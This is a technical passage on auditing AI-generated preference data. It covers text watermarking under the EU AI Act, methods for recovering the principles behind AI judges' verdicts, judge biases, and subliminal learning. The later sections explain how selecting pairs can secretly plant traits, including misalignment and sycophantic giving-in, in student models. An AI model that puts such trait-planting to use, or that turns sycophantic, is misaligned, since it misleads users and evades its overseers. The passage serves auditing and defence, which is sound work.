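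A short prompt can still come from a watermarked response. Sander and colleagues asked their model for 20 instructions with answers at a time, and a response of that size would normally pass the threshold even if each instruction were only a line long.

The code requires only a watermark for plain text, which can't hold metadata. Most other formats also need signed metadata. Including the model's name and version is optional, so a mark in plain text may identify only the provider. Providers can choose to keep logs to confirm exact matches, but they must delete the logs once they no longer need them for that purpose.

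Signatories have to offer a free detector, though smaller providers may charge heavy users. For free-form text, signatories may restrict the detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers. They have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Until then, an auditor who doesn't know which company's model wrote a text may have to try each company's detector.

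### Whether a lab has to mark its own training data

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, suggest that private training data usually needs no mark. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. The running example is development in the ordinary sense of the word, because an unreleased checkpoint writes every answer and the lab uses the answers to train the model it will release.

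The answer is less clear if the generator is already on the market, like the three GPT-5 models that OpenAI named as sources of data for GPT-6 Astra. The lab could then rely on the guidelines' exclusion for output that passes only between machines, without any exposure to people. That description fits a pipeline in which one model writes, another judges and a program does the training. But employees should read a sample of the pairs, and doing so could weaken the lab's claim to the exclusion.

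The lab could still reasonably argue that the duty doesn't apply. The guidelines link the duty to the risk that people will be deceived about where content came from, and an employee checking a file of synthetic pairs already knows where they came from. The guidelines also exclude output that stays inside a closed product-development workflow, although their examples are film, animation, games and advertising. A separate exemption for internal business use is less helpful because it covers only "strictly technical" output, and advice about a tenant's deposit is hard to describe that way. Article 50(2) probably doesn't cover pairs that a lab generates and uses privately, but no court has settled the question.

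Once the pairs are published, people can read them, so the exclusion for machines becomes much harder to rely on. The Act also excludes systems and output used solely for scientific research, but a company would struggle to meet that condition if it released a dataset for others to train commercial products on. Before generating data it might publish, a lab should therefore decide whether to watermark it. Adding a watermark to finished text changes some of the words, so the recorded verdicts would refer to answers that are no longer in the dataset.

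The guidelines exclude single words, data labels, source code and a model's chain of thought from marking. In a preference dataset, this exempts bare verdicts and pairs of computer programs, and probably any reasoning the judge writes before its verdict.

Open models leave another gap because a lab that runs one on its own servers controls the software that picks the tokens, so the text may have no green-list mark unless the lab adds it. The Commission encourages companies that release only a model to build marking into it, but Article 50 doesn't require this.

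### Claude's watermark and who can check it

Anthropic has signed the code and marks text at the model level, so a customer can get marked text even when the law might not require it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support text watermarks. The marks apply worldwide to text generated through Anthropic's own API and, for nearly all of these models, through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. So a lab in Japan that has Claude write 100,000 answers will usually receive marked text.

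For six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic warns that the mark may be unreliable if the customer changes the temperature or the limits on sampling. This matters for preference data because developers often change these settings to get two different answers to the same prompt. An auditor who finds no mark should check the settings in the generation record before concluding that another company's model wrote the answers. Claude Sonnet 4, which Kutasov and colleagues used, isn't on the list.

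Anthropic offers the watermark detector in private preview to eligible organisations, such as regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Selected companies can also use it if they need to check marks on their own Claude output to comply with the Act.

The AI Office or a university research group could therefore apply. Eligibility is less clear for a commercial auditing firm, or for a lab that wants to find out if Claude wrote half of a public prompt dataset. Anthropic plans to widen access and lets others register their interest.

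Access to the detector might not be enough for a radioactivity test. The detector checks whether a piece of text has the mark, while a radioactivity test needs a score for each token so that the tester can remove repeats. Anthropic hasn't said in its public explanation which algorithm it uses or how large the window is, so outsiders can't easily estimate how strong a trace Claude's text would leave in another model. Anthropic could run the test itself, but in a dispute over its ban on training competing models, it would be providing the expert evidence for its own accusation.

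Anthropic describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive". Claude may only have proofread, translated or summarised someone else's work. For example, the detector might flag answers that people wrote and Claude only tidied up.

A missing mark is also inconclusive. According to Anthropic, a passage Claude wrote may show no mark if it is very short or has been heavily edited, translated or mixed with other writing. Claude may also have written the passage before Anthropic added marking to the model used.

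### Matching the mark to the record

A watermark is most useful for checking whether a record names the right generator model. If the record names one company's model but most of the long answers have another company's watermark, the auditor has good reason to doubt the record. The mismatch could be innocent if the second company's model edited the answers or its outputs were used to train the model that wrote them, but a complete lineage should mention either one.

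Under the code, anyone who runs a detector can ask for a signed result containing a hash of the text, an identifier for the detector and the time. The lab could store these results with its signed manifests as evidence. A signatory that replaces its detector must ensure the new one can still detect the old marks, so an auditor should be able to repeat the test years later.

A watermark can't show what instructions the generator followed, such as the ones Kutasov and colleagues deleted before training. In a green-list watermark, the key and the preceding tokens determine the green list by the same rule whatever the instructions are. A detector could link replies written with and without the deleted instructions to the same provider, but it couldn't recover the instructions themselves.

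The watermark reveals even less about the values in the data. If the lab in the running example reversed all 82,000 verdicts, the score any detector gives each answer would not change.

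## Reading the values back out of the data

Suppose an auditor receives the 82,000 pairs with their verdicts but without the constitution, the judge's prompts or the rationales. Much preference data is published this way. The auditor then has to work out which principles could have produced the verdicts. This is useful even when a lab has published its constitution, because the auditor can compare the published principles with those recovered from the data.

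### Sorting texts by a fixed list of values

The simplest approach is to decide in advance which values to look for and then count them. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) uses a list drawn from articles on human values in nine journals, most of them philosophical. The list has seven headings: information seeking, wisdom and knowledge, duty and accountability, civility and tolerance, empathy and helpfulness, well-being and peace, and justice and rights. Five researchers sorted 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF, a large dataset of human judgments that Anthropic released in 2022, under these headings. The researchers then trained a small language model on their labels and used it to classify three whole datasets. People checked 500 of the model's labels and found 84 per cent correct.

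Information seeking accounted for 37 per cent of the hand-labelled texts, wisdom and knowledge for 31 per cent, and justice and rights for only 3 per cent. Obi and colleagues worry that models trained on data like this will handle ethical questions badly in fields such as medicine and law enforcement.

These figures describe what the conversations are about, but they are almost no guide to what the verdicts reward, because they would hardly change if every verdict were reversed. In HH-RLHF, the classifier put 33.84 per cent of the chosen texts and 33.71 per cent of the rejected ones under wisdom and knowledge, and 1.76 per cent of each under justice and rights.

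The design of the study probably contributes to this. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair are mostly identical, and the classifier reads at most 128 tokens, so it may often stop before it reaches the part that differs. For a second dataset, the researchers classified only one of the two answers, whether or not it was the preferred one. The third contains a single GPT-4 answer to each instruction, so it has no preferences between answers to explain.

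A heading also doesn't indicate whether an answer upholds the value. Obi and colleagues found offensive replies among the chosen texts under civility and tolerance, including one that suggested calling women "Wombo". An auditor can use the method to find out that a dataset barely touches on justice, but not which side the judge took when it did.

### Having a model propose the principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the verdicts instead. Their method has five steps:

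1. A language model reads one pair with its verdict and proposes short rules that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A second prompt asks for rules that favour bad traits, because a single prompt rarely produced both kinds.
2. Software groups rules that have similar meanings.
3. It keeps one rule from each group, chosen at random.
4. A model applies each remaining rule to each pair. It votes for one of the answers or marks the rule as irrelevant.
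5. Software drops rules that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs, ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keeps the best few, usually five.

The rules that remain form a recovered constitution. To test it, a model reads the constitution and tries to predict the verdicts.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) defines three measures of how well this works. Coverage is the share of pairs to which a principle applies. Accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the principle favours the recorded winner. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of held-out verdicts that the whole set of principles predicts correctly; guessing would score 50 per cent.

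In the running example, suppose the auditor recovers the principle "prefer the answer that admits uncertainty". It applies to 20,000 of the 82,000 pairs, so its coverage is 24 per cent. It favours the recorded winner in 15,000 of them, so its accuracy is 75 per cent. If the auditor had only this principle and tossed a coin for the other 62,000 pairs, the expected share of correct predictions would be

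$$\frac{15{,}000 + 0.5 \times 62{,}000}{82{,}000} \approx 0.56$$

A principle that is right three times out of four when it applies improves on chance by only 6 percentage points overall, because it doesn't apply to most of the data.

The 10 per cent cut-off could also exclude principles that the lab used. Principle 7 governed 7,571 of the pairs the lab kept, or 9 per cent, and principle 11 governed 6 per cent. If the recovered versions applied only to those pairs, the method would discard both. An auditor who knows that a constitution has many principles should lower the threshold.

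Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each judged by four people. They recovered principles from 65 pairs and used them to try to predict the verdicts on another 65. GPT-4o correctly predicted 68 per cent of the verdicts with the recovered constitution and 73 per cent without it. GPT-4o's default judgements were already close to the annotators', so the 68 per cent score is no evidence that the principles explained the verdicts.

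The researchers then reversed all the verdicts and repeated the test. GPT-4o predicted only 27 per cent of the reversed verdicts without a constitution and 66 per cent with one recovered from the reversed data, so most of its accuracy in this case came from the principles. Testing and filtering the principles mattered, because a random selection of them scored only 41 per cent. Anyone auditing AI-judged data should also test their model without a constitution, since it may well have the same preferences as the judge.

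Another useful check is to test the constitution recovered from one dataset on another. Findeis and colleagues did this with verdicts from two groups of people born in different regions, taken from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. The first group's constitution, which stressed concise answers, predicted 77 per cent of that group's verdicts and only 38 per cent of the second group's. The second group's constitution predicted 61 per cent of that group's verdicts and 50 per cent of the first group's. The samples were small, and the researchers tested each constitution on the same pairs they had recovered it from, so the scores within each group are probably too high.

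### Finding the differences before the preferences

A dataset can show a preference for a trait only if the answers within its pairs differ in that trait. If both answers to every question about landlords are equally polite, those pairs can't teach a model to be polite. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) therefore first identify how the answers differ, which they call the measurable preferences, and then test which differences predict which answer was preferred.

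The method begins with an embedding model, which turns each answer in a pair into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features, describes the difference. It has 32 features, and about four are active for a typical pair.

The features have no names yet, so a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model judges 300 other pairs by that description. The researchers keep the feature only if those judgments match the feature's actual values better than chance would explain.

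The last step is a regression that estimates how each feature affects the probability that answer A wins:

$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ measures how much more of feature $j$ there is in answer A than in answer B, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$ is a constant. If $\beta_j$ is positive, the feature tends to help an answer win against another of the same length.

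Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Most of the verdicts came from people, but one dataset, the Tülu 3 mixture, also includes AI verdicts. The features captured about two-thirds of the predictive signal that a reward model found in the same data. In one dataset, some annotators explained their choices in writing. At least one of the features active for a pair of responses matched the annotator's explanation 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen features. An auditor who has a judge's rationales could run the same check.

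On LMArena, a website where the public votes on answers from competing chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the answer that beat the refusal was often unsafe. The researchers reversed the verdicts in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 9 to 46 per cent, where guessing would score 25, with no measurable loss in its other abilities. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the verdicts linked to the feature changed what the model learned.

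A feature can predict verdicts and still mislead readers about the reasons for them. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely reason. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A model trained on the data could still learn to avoid the subject when it is relevant.

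Preferences also conflict between datasets. Flippant jokes help an answer win on Reddit and LMArena but count against it in HH-RLHF. A lab that combines several datasets should therefore audit the combined data as well as each dataset.

Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, using each method's ten strongest features per dataset. With length held constant, 43 of their 50 features were statistically significant predictors of the verdicts, compared with 28 of 50 for the older method, which also missed the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena. They acknowledge that counting significant features is only one way to compare the methods. The older method tends to find broad principles and theirs finds specific habits, so an auditor could reasonably use both.

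The newer method uses embeddings, which rarely capture whether an answer is correct, and this weakness matters for factual advice. In pair 041377, the method might detect that one answer sounds more certain about the law, but it probably wouldn't detect that the certainty is unjustified.

### Preferences that no constitution states

The three judge biases that Song describes, which concern order, length and the judge's own style, also act as preferences. No lab would put them in a constitution, but a model in training learns from them as it does from any other preference. An auditor has to look for each one in a different way.

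| Bias | How it appears in the data | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The first answer shown wins more than half the time | Shuffling the answers, or not storing the order |
| Length | The longer answer wins more often, even when the extra words add nothing | Holding length constant in the analysis |
| Own style | The judge rates its own family's answers higher than other judges do | Missing generator names |

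If the software shuffled the answers and showed each pair to the judge once, the first answer should win about half the time. In 82,000 pairs, chance would rarely move that share by more than 0.4 percentage points, so even 51 per cent would suggest a position bias. The auditor should check this before using the recovery methods. Movva and colleagues shuffle the answers at random, and Clifford and colleagues add a mirrored copy of each pair. Both steps keep position from affecting the analysis, but they erase the evidence of bias.

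The lab in the running example dropped every pair whose verdict changed with the order of the two answers. Position therefore doesn't decide which answer wins in the remaining pairs, but it did affect which pairs the lab kept.

Length bias is usually weak but applies to nearly every pair. Findeis and colleagues tested candidate biases on PRISM and found that a principle favouring "overly lengthy" answers had 97 per cent coverage and 58 per cent accuracy, while one favouring numbered lists had 72 per cent accuracy but only 18 per cent coverage. With random guesses for the remaining pairs, the length principle would predict about 57 per cent of all verdicts and the list principle about 54 per cent, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would wrongly treat the list bias as the greater concern.

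A longer answer can also win because it is better, as in pair 041377, where the extra words explain that the rules vary from place to place. The most informative pairs have one answer that is longer but adds nothing new. An auditor who uses the regression by Movva and colleagues should also run it without the length term, because that term otherwise absorbs this bias.

A judge's preference for its own style is the hardest to establish. GPT-4 scored some of its own answers in UltraFeedback, but a high win rate for those answers wouldn't prove bias, because GPT-4 may have been one of the best of the 17 generators. If a second judge from another model family scored the same answers and GPT-4's lead shrank, bias would be a likely explanation. In the running example, the judge wrote both answers, so it can't favour one source over another. It might still prefer whichever answer is more typical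 of its own writing, but testing that would require the checkpoint.

AI models' judgments of good conduct can also agree with each other but differ from people's. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Even after training, in 26 per cent of the pairs the model gave a higher score to the answer people had rejected. The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo label every answer as helpful or not and harmless or not, and used the labels to work out which answer it preferred.

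They grouped the pairs by whether the reward model agreed with people before and after it trained on the dataset. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people in 86 per cent of the pairs where the reward model agreed both times, but in only 34 per cent of those where it disagreed both times. These rates appear to exclude the 73 per cent of pairs in the dataset where GPT-4 Turbo found no difference between the answers.

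When one AI model differed from the human verdict, a separately trained model usually differed in the same direction. One possible reason is that people made mistakes, and Revel and colleagues found that many of the answers were hard to tell apart. Another is that the two models learned similar ideas from similar pre-training data, which the researchers could not check. They also warn that some of the labels changed when they used a different labelling model.

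Agreement between an AI judge and an AI annotator is therefore weak evidence that the verdicts match human values. An auditor should have people read a sample, concentrating on pairs where AI models agree with each other and earlier human annotators did not.

### Why several constitutions can fit the same data

A recovered constitution lists considerations but doesn't specify how to combine them, such as when one principle favours the candid answer and another the concise one. Clifford and colleagues therefore divide the work into three roles. The discoverer model proposes principles. The annotator model decides whether each principle applies to a pair of answers and which answer it favours. The executor turns those judgements, or the text of the constitution, into a final verdict.

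The executor can be a language model that reads the constitution, as in the tests by Findeis and colleagues, or a simple rule that anyone can check by hand. Clifford and colleagues compared five executors on AlpacaEval, PRISM and data from LMArena, using six models and constitutions of 30 principles. The table gives the average reconstruction accuracy on held-out pairs, first with principles from the original method and then with those from a refined version.

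| Executor | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads the constitution | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote of the principles that apply | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate principle that applies | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The best result, about 65 per cent, is only 15 points better than guessing. But no method could predict every verdict, because the human verdicts are inconsistent. The best reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on Community Alignment predicted only about 69 per cent of held-out verdicts. The datasets differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the shortfall comes from the inconsistent verdicts and not from the principles.

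The choice of executor affects individual verdicts more than these averages show. With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote agreed on only 73 per cent of pairs. The language model can fill gaps in the constitution with its own preferences, so some of its accuracy comes from the model rather than the principles. Decision trees are poorly suited to counting votes. A tree that exactly reproduced a majority vote of 29 principles would need at least $2^{14}$, or 16,384, end points.

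Annotators also read the same principle differently. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they favoured the same answer about 73 per cent of the time. When the same model annotated the pairs twice, it agreed with itself about 81 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreement between models would therefore occur even with a single model, but the remaining 8 points or so reflect real differences in how the models understand the words.

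The refined method, ICAI+, tests each candidate principle on up to 100 pairs and drops it early if it rarely applies or does little better than chance. If a principle is only moderately accurate, the discoverer rewrites it using examples where it succeeded and examples where it failed. The new version often contains an exception, as in preferring specific details "except when the prompt requests brevity".

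With refined principles, agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose from 73 to 78 per cent. The language model gained only 1 point in accuracy, but the majority vote gained 4 and was then almost as accurate. This is the most useful result for auditors, because they can replace the opaque language model with a transparent majority vote while losing very little accuracy. The refinement did not significantly improve agreement between different annotators.

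Testing on held-out pairs is essential, because a rule that perfectly explains a couple of verdicts is easy to find and usually means nothing. In one run on AlpacaEval, the median principle applied to 0.4 per cent of the 520 training pairs, or about two pairs, and its accuracy was 100 per cent. On new pairs, those principles averaged 59 per cent accuracy.

Different constitutions can score about equally well, even on held-out pairs. Clifford and colleagues recovered one constitution from PRISM with DeepSeek v3.1 and another with GPT-4o mini, and these predicted 65.7 and 66.0 per cent of the held-out verdicts, respectively. DeepSeek's principles included showing understanding of the user's concern and staying in character, while GPT-4o mini's included inviting further discussion and giving practical advice about cash flow.

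One reason is that good qualities tend to occur together. Suppose that in 18,000 of the 20,000 pairs to which the auditor's principle about uncertainty applies, the answer that admits uncertainty is also the longer one. A principle that favoured length would make the same predictions for those 18,000 pairs and could differ only on the other 2,000. If each principle were right in half of those 2,000, both would have the same 75 per cent accuracy, and the totals would not show which one the judge had followed.

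The auditor should therefore examine the 2,000 pairs where the principles conflict. If the verdicts favor uncertainty in 1,800 of those pairs, length is a poor explanation for the verdicts. If the dataset contains no such pairs, the auditor can't use the verdicts to tell the two principles apart, and a model trained on them might learn either.

The executor can also cause two very different constitutions to get similar scores. When principles are vague or apply to few pairs, the language model acting as executor supplies most of the verdicts from its own preferences. An auditor can reduce this problem by using several discoverers, giving more weight to principles that more than one of them finds, and naming the annotator and executor beside every score. Clifford and colleagues also suggest having people review pairs whose predicted verdict changes with the model, since these often reveal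 a vague principle or an unresolved conflict.

A dataset can still carry harmful values even if the constitution recovered from it contains no harmful principles. Findeis and colleagues warn that their method will miss some biases, particularly social and cultural ones that affect few pairs. In the running example, an employee who reversed 500 verdicts on one topic would have changed only 0.6 per cent of the data, far below the method's usual threshold. None of these methods can find a value that passes to a trained model without any readable sign in the text.

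### Scoring recovery against a known constitution

With synthetic data, an auditor can check whether the recovered principles are right, because the lab has the constitution on file. The auditor can recover a list of principles from the data without seeing the constitution, then compare the two. Researchers can't do this with human verdicts, because nobody wrote the principles down and the annotators may not know them.

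Findeis and colleagues ran a small version of this test. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write three sets of 30 pairs, each based on three known rules, and used the same model to recover the rules. The table shows the share of verdicts the model then predicted.

| Rules behind the verdicts | No constitution | Recovered constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer truthful, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92% |
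| The same rules reversed | 0% | 84% |
| Prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon to raspberry ice cream | 38% | 87% |

The method clearly extracted useful information from the second and third sets, although the researchers tested it on the same 30 pairs it had learned from. They scored the predicted verdicts but compared the recovered principles with the true rules only by reading them.

In the third set, the stated rule is green over blue, but the best recovered constitution favours blue. The highest score on this set was 29 correct verdicts out of 30. If the verdicts had favoured green, a model following that constitution should have got all ten colour pairs wrong and scored no more than 20. The data therefore probably favoured blue. If so, the method was right and the documentation contained the kind of error an auditor would hope to catch in a lab's record.

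The running example would allow a much stricter test, because the lab recorded which principle the judge drew for each pair. The recovered principle about admitting uncertainty resembles principle 7, which favours candour about the limits of an answer's information. Suppose the recovered principle applies to 7,000 of the pairs judged under principle 7 and favours the winner in 6,500 of them, or 93 per cent. It must then favour the winner in 8,500 of the other 13,000 pairs it covers, or 65 per cent. This gap would be good evidence that the auditor had found principle 7. If the accuracy were 75 per cent in both groups, the recovered principle would more likely reflect something the judge rewards under every principle, such as length.

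The auditor could repeat this for all 12 principles and count how many have a match. Recovered principles that match nothing in the constitution deserve the most attention, because they may be biases of the judge.

Even the true constitution wouldn't predict every verdict in this dataset, because the judge applied one principle to each pair and someone who has only the pairs doesn't know which. If nine of the 12 principles favour answer 1 and three favour answer 2, the best prediction is answer 1, which will be right 75 per cent of the time. The lab could estimate the ceiling, the highest accuracy possible across the dataset, by having the judge apply all 12 principles to 400 pairs, for about $48. A reconstruction accuracy of 70 per cent would be disappointing if the ceiling were 95 per cent, but close to the best possible if it were 72.

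## Testing what the data teaches by training on it

Recovered principles can explain only which answer was preferred, but a model trained on the data learns from every token of both answers, including patterns that no reader would notice. The direct way to find out what a model learns from the data is to train one on it and see what changes.

### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), mostly with favourite animals, which are easy to measure. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure, which has four steps:

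1. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves a particular animal, and the teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Software discards any continuation that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. A student model trains on 10,000 of the remaining continuations without seeing the system prompt.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

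In the original study, GPT-4.1 nano named the owl about 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent afterwards, even though a search of the training data for owls would have found nothing to remove. Student models could pick up misaligned behaviour in the same way.

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect this if the teacher and student start from the same weights. In simplified form, suppose that the teacher acquires its trait through training, which moves its weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Its output for some input then changes by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how each output responds to each weight. The student takes one small step, of size $\eta$, to bring its own output closer to the teacher's. If squared error measures the gap, then

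$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^{\mathsf T}J\,\Delta_T \quad\text{and so}\quad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. Even when the input is a list of numbers, the step tends to move the student closer to the weights that produce the preference for owls. The guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its $J$ is different. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models in their tests.

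### How easily a trait transfers

Nief and colleagues argued that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a common technique that trains a small add-on to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves. With a medium-sized add-on, training raised the share of answers in which Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent. With a very large add-on, the share was about 10 per cent, and training all the weights had no effect. When they replaced the system prompt used in training with ChatGPT's, the share for the medium-sized add-on fell from 50.4 to 19.9 per cent.

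Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, showed that the first of these limits came from the training settings. With a suitable learning rate and enough data, the trait transferred at every add-on size. It also transferred when training changed all the weights, although this took up to a million examples. Training twice on 25,800 different examples worked better than training 40 times on 10,000. Because the effect is sensitive to settings, failing to find it is weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

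Transfer can also occur between different base models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared small open models that differed in one respect at a time. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did, then measured how much the probability rose in those students.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
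|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model is therefore a strong risk factor, but not a requirement. When the student wrote its own text and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each next token, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. Most of these experiments used a model with 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfer between models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's language. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports similar transfer in larger models that also process images, though the amount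 again varied widely across models and preferences.

### Hidden effects in preference pairs

A preference dataset can carry a hidden trait even if no model with that trait wrote any of it. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed this by choosing pairs from ordinary datasets. Their method, Logit-Linear Selection, starts with a system prompt $s$ that describes a trait, such as always replying in Spanish. It gives each pair, with prompt $p$, winner $r^+$ and loser $r^-$, the score

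$$w = \log\frac{P(r^+\mid s,p)}{P(r^-\mid s,p)} - \log\frac{P(r^+\mid p)}{P(r^-\mid p)}$$

The score $w$ measures how much the system prompt strengthens a model's preference for the recorded winner. If the prompt raises the winner's log-probability by 0.3 and the loser's by 0.1, $w$ is 0.2. The method keeps the highest-scoring pairs, and the student trains on them without the system prompt.

Students trained on these subsets came to prefer certain animals, took on other personas or replied in a language that the data didn't contain. The researchers first filtered out examples directly related to the trait, according to Syla and Li's (2026) notes on a lecture with the same title.

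The proposed explanation is that a model's log-probabilities are approximately linear:

$$\log P(r\mid s,p) \approx \langle \psi(p,r),\,\phi(s)\rangle$$

Here the vectors $\phi(s)$ and $\psi(p,r)$ represent the system prompt and the prompt-answer pair, each with around 10,000 numbers. Each pair points slightly towards or away from every trait that a system prompt can describe. Suppose each pair pushes a model by one unit in a random direction. In 10,000 dimensions, the push along any one trait's direction is typically about 0.01, which is too small to notice. But if someone selects 25,000 pairs that all push towards one trait, by 0.008 on average, the total is 200 units, compared with about 1.6 for 25,000 random pairs.

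This account assumes that training leaves the $\psi$ vectors mostly unchanged and that they are similar across models. The second assumption would explain why pairs selected with one model also affect others. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) reproduced that result in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They used a 1-billion-parameter model to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs for sycophancy or misalignment, and training on those pairs also strengthened the trait in students from other model families.

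These researchers planted the traits on purpose, but Blank, Ying and colleagues found an accidental case in the data for Olmo 3 (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and measured how often a model switched to a wrong one. The rate rose from 12 per cent before preference training to 32 per cent after it.

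Almost none of the data resembles this behaviour. Only 4 per cent of the examples have more than one turn, and a user corrects a fact in only 11. An AI judge found that 5.9 per cent of winning answers and 6.4 per cent of losing ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one answer in a pair accepted a false premise, that answer won 10.6 per cent of the time. An auditor who read the pairs to find the principles they teach would reasonably conclude that they discourage sycophancy.

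The cause was the choice of generators. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the winning answers for half the data, gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the losing ones. A model trained on that half alone gave in 35 per cent of the time. When the winning and losing answers were swapped, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent. Across 15 models trained on answers from different generators, the logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so the trained models may have been learning to resemble a more capable model in general, including its faults, but the result is the same for an auditor.

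### What the record has to include

A generation record should give the base model and exact starting weights of every generator and of every model trained on the data. In the running example, the released model starts from the checkpoint of 9 March, which also wrote all the answers. Tang and colleagues found the strongest transfer in same-model cases like this one. The lab's record for the whole dataset lists two models trained on it, but not their starting weights.

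A generator's trait that affects both answers equally should mostly cancel in DPO, as a watermark would, but a judge's trait would not, because it affects which answer wins. None of these studies gave a judge a hidden trait and tested whether it passed to a student, but Logit-Linear Selection shows that choosing between existing texts can be enough to pass on a trait. Filters also choose between existing texts, so they could pass on traits in the same way.

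The record should also cover how each generator was made, because testing a generator's behaviour does not show how much of a preference it will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that stated a preference either at the start or at the end. Both kinds of teacher expressed the preference about equally strongly, but those trained on documents that stated it at the start passed on much less of it.

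### A test with and without the dataset

An auditor can test a dataset directly by training one model on it, training others on control data, and asking all of them the same questions. In the running example, a good test would compare four versions of one starting model:

| Version | Training data | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The 82,000 pairs as recorded | |
| Untrained | None | The total effect of training |
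| Shuffled | The same pairs, with a coin toss deciding each winner | The effect of the verdicts |
| Substitute | The same prompts, with answers and verdicts from an unrelated model | The effect of the lab's checkpoint |

The shuffled version matters most for an audit of values because it contains exactly the same text as the test version. Comparing two releases of a dataset is less informative. Chang and Zhu, for example, do not treat the growth of their speech collection from 221 to 313 clips as an experiment, because the test clips changed along with the training clips.

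The auditor should settle the questions before training anything. For this dataset, they might cover candour, flattery and tenancy advice, as well as politics and other subjects absent from the pairs. Some should continue for several turns, since Blank and colleagues' effect appears only after the user objects. The auditor should ask the questions under several system prompts, including the one from training, and where possible read the model's probabilities as well as its answers. In one of Feng's runs, the probability of "cat" rose steadily for a thousand steps before the word appeared in sampled answers. The auditor should exclude any model that has started to produce gibberish, because its answers no longer reflect a preference.

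Suppose the untrained model flatters the user in 10 per cent of its answers, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 15 per cent. With about 680 independent answers from each version, the auditor would detect it four times out of five. But two training runs on identical data also give different models. If the flattery rate has a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, and the auditor trains each version $n$ times, the standard error of the difference is

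$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With $s$ at 4 percentage points and three runs, this is 3.3 points, so a 5-point rise could easily be chance, however many questions the auditor asks. With ten runs it is 1.8 points, and the same rise would be convincing. The auditor should also combine the questions into a few scores in advance. If 200 separate questions each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about ten will show a difference that isn't there.

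Ten training runs on this dataset can show what it teaches, but another dataset from the same pipeline might teach something different. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the data affected transfer much more than the seed used in training. A lab that plans to reuse a pipeline should therefore test several batches from it.

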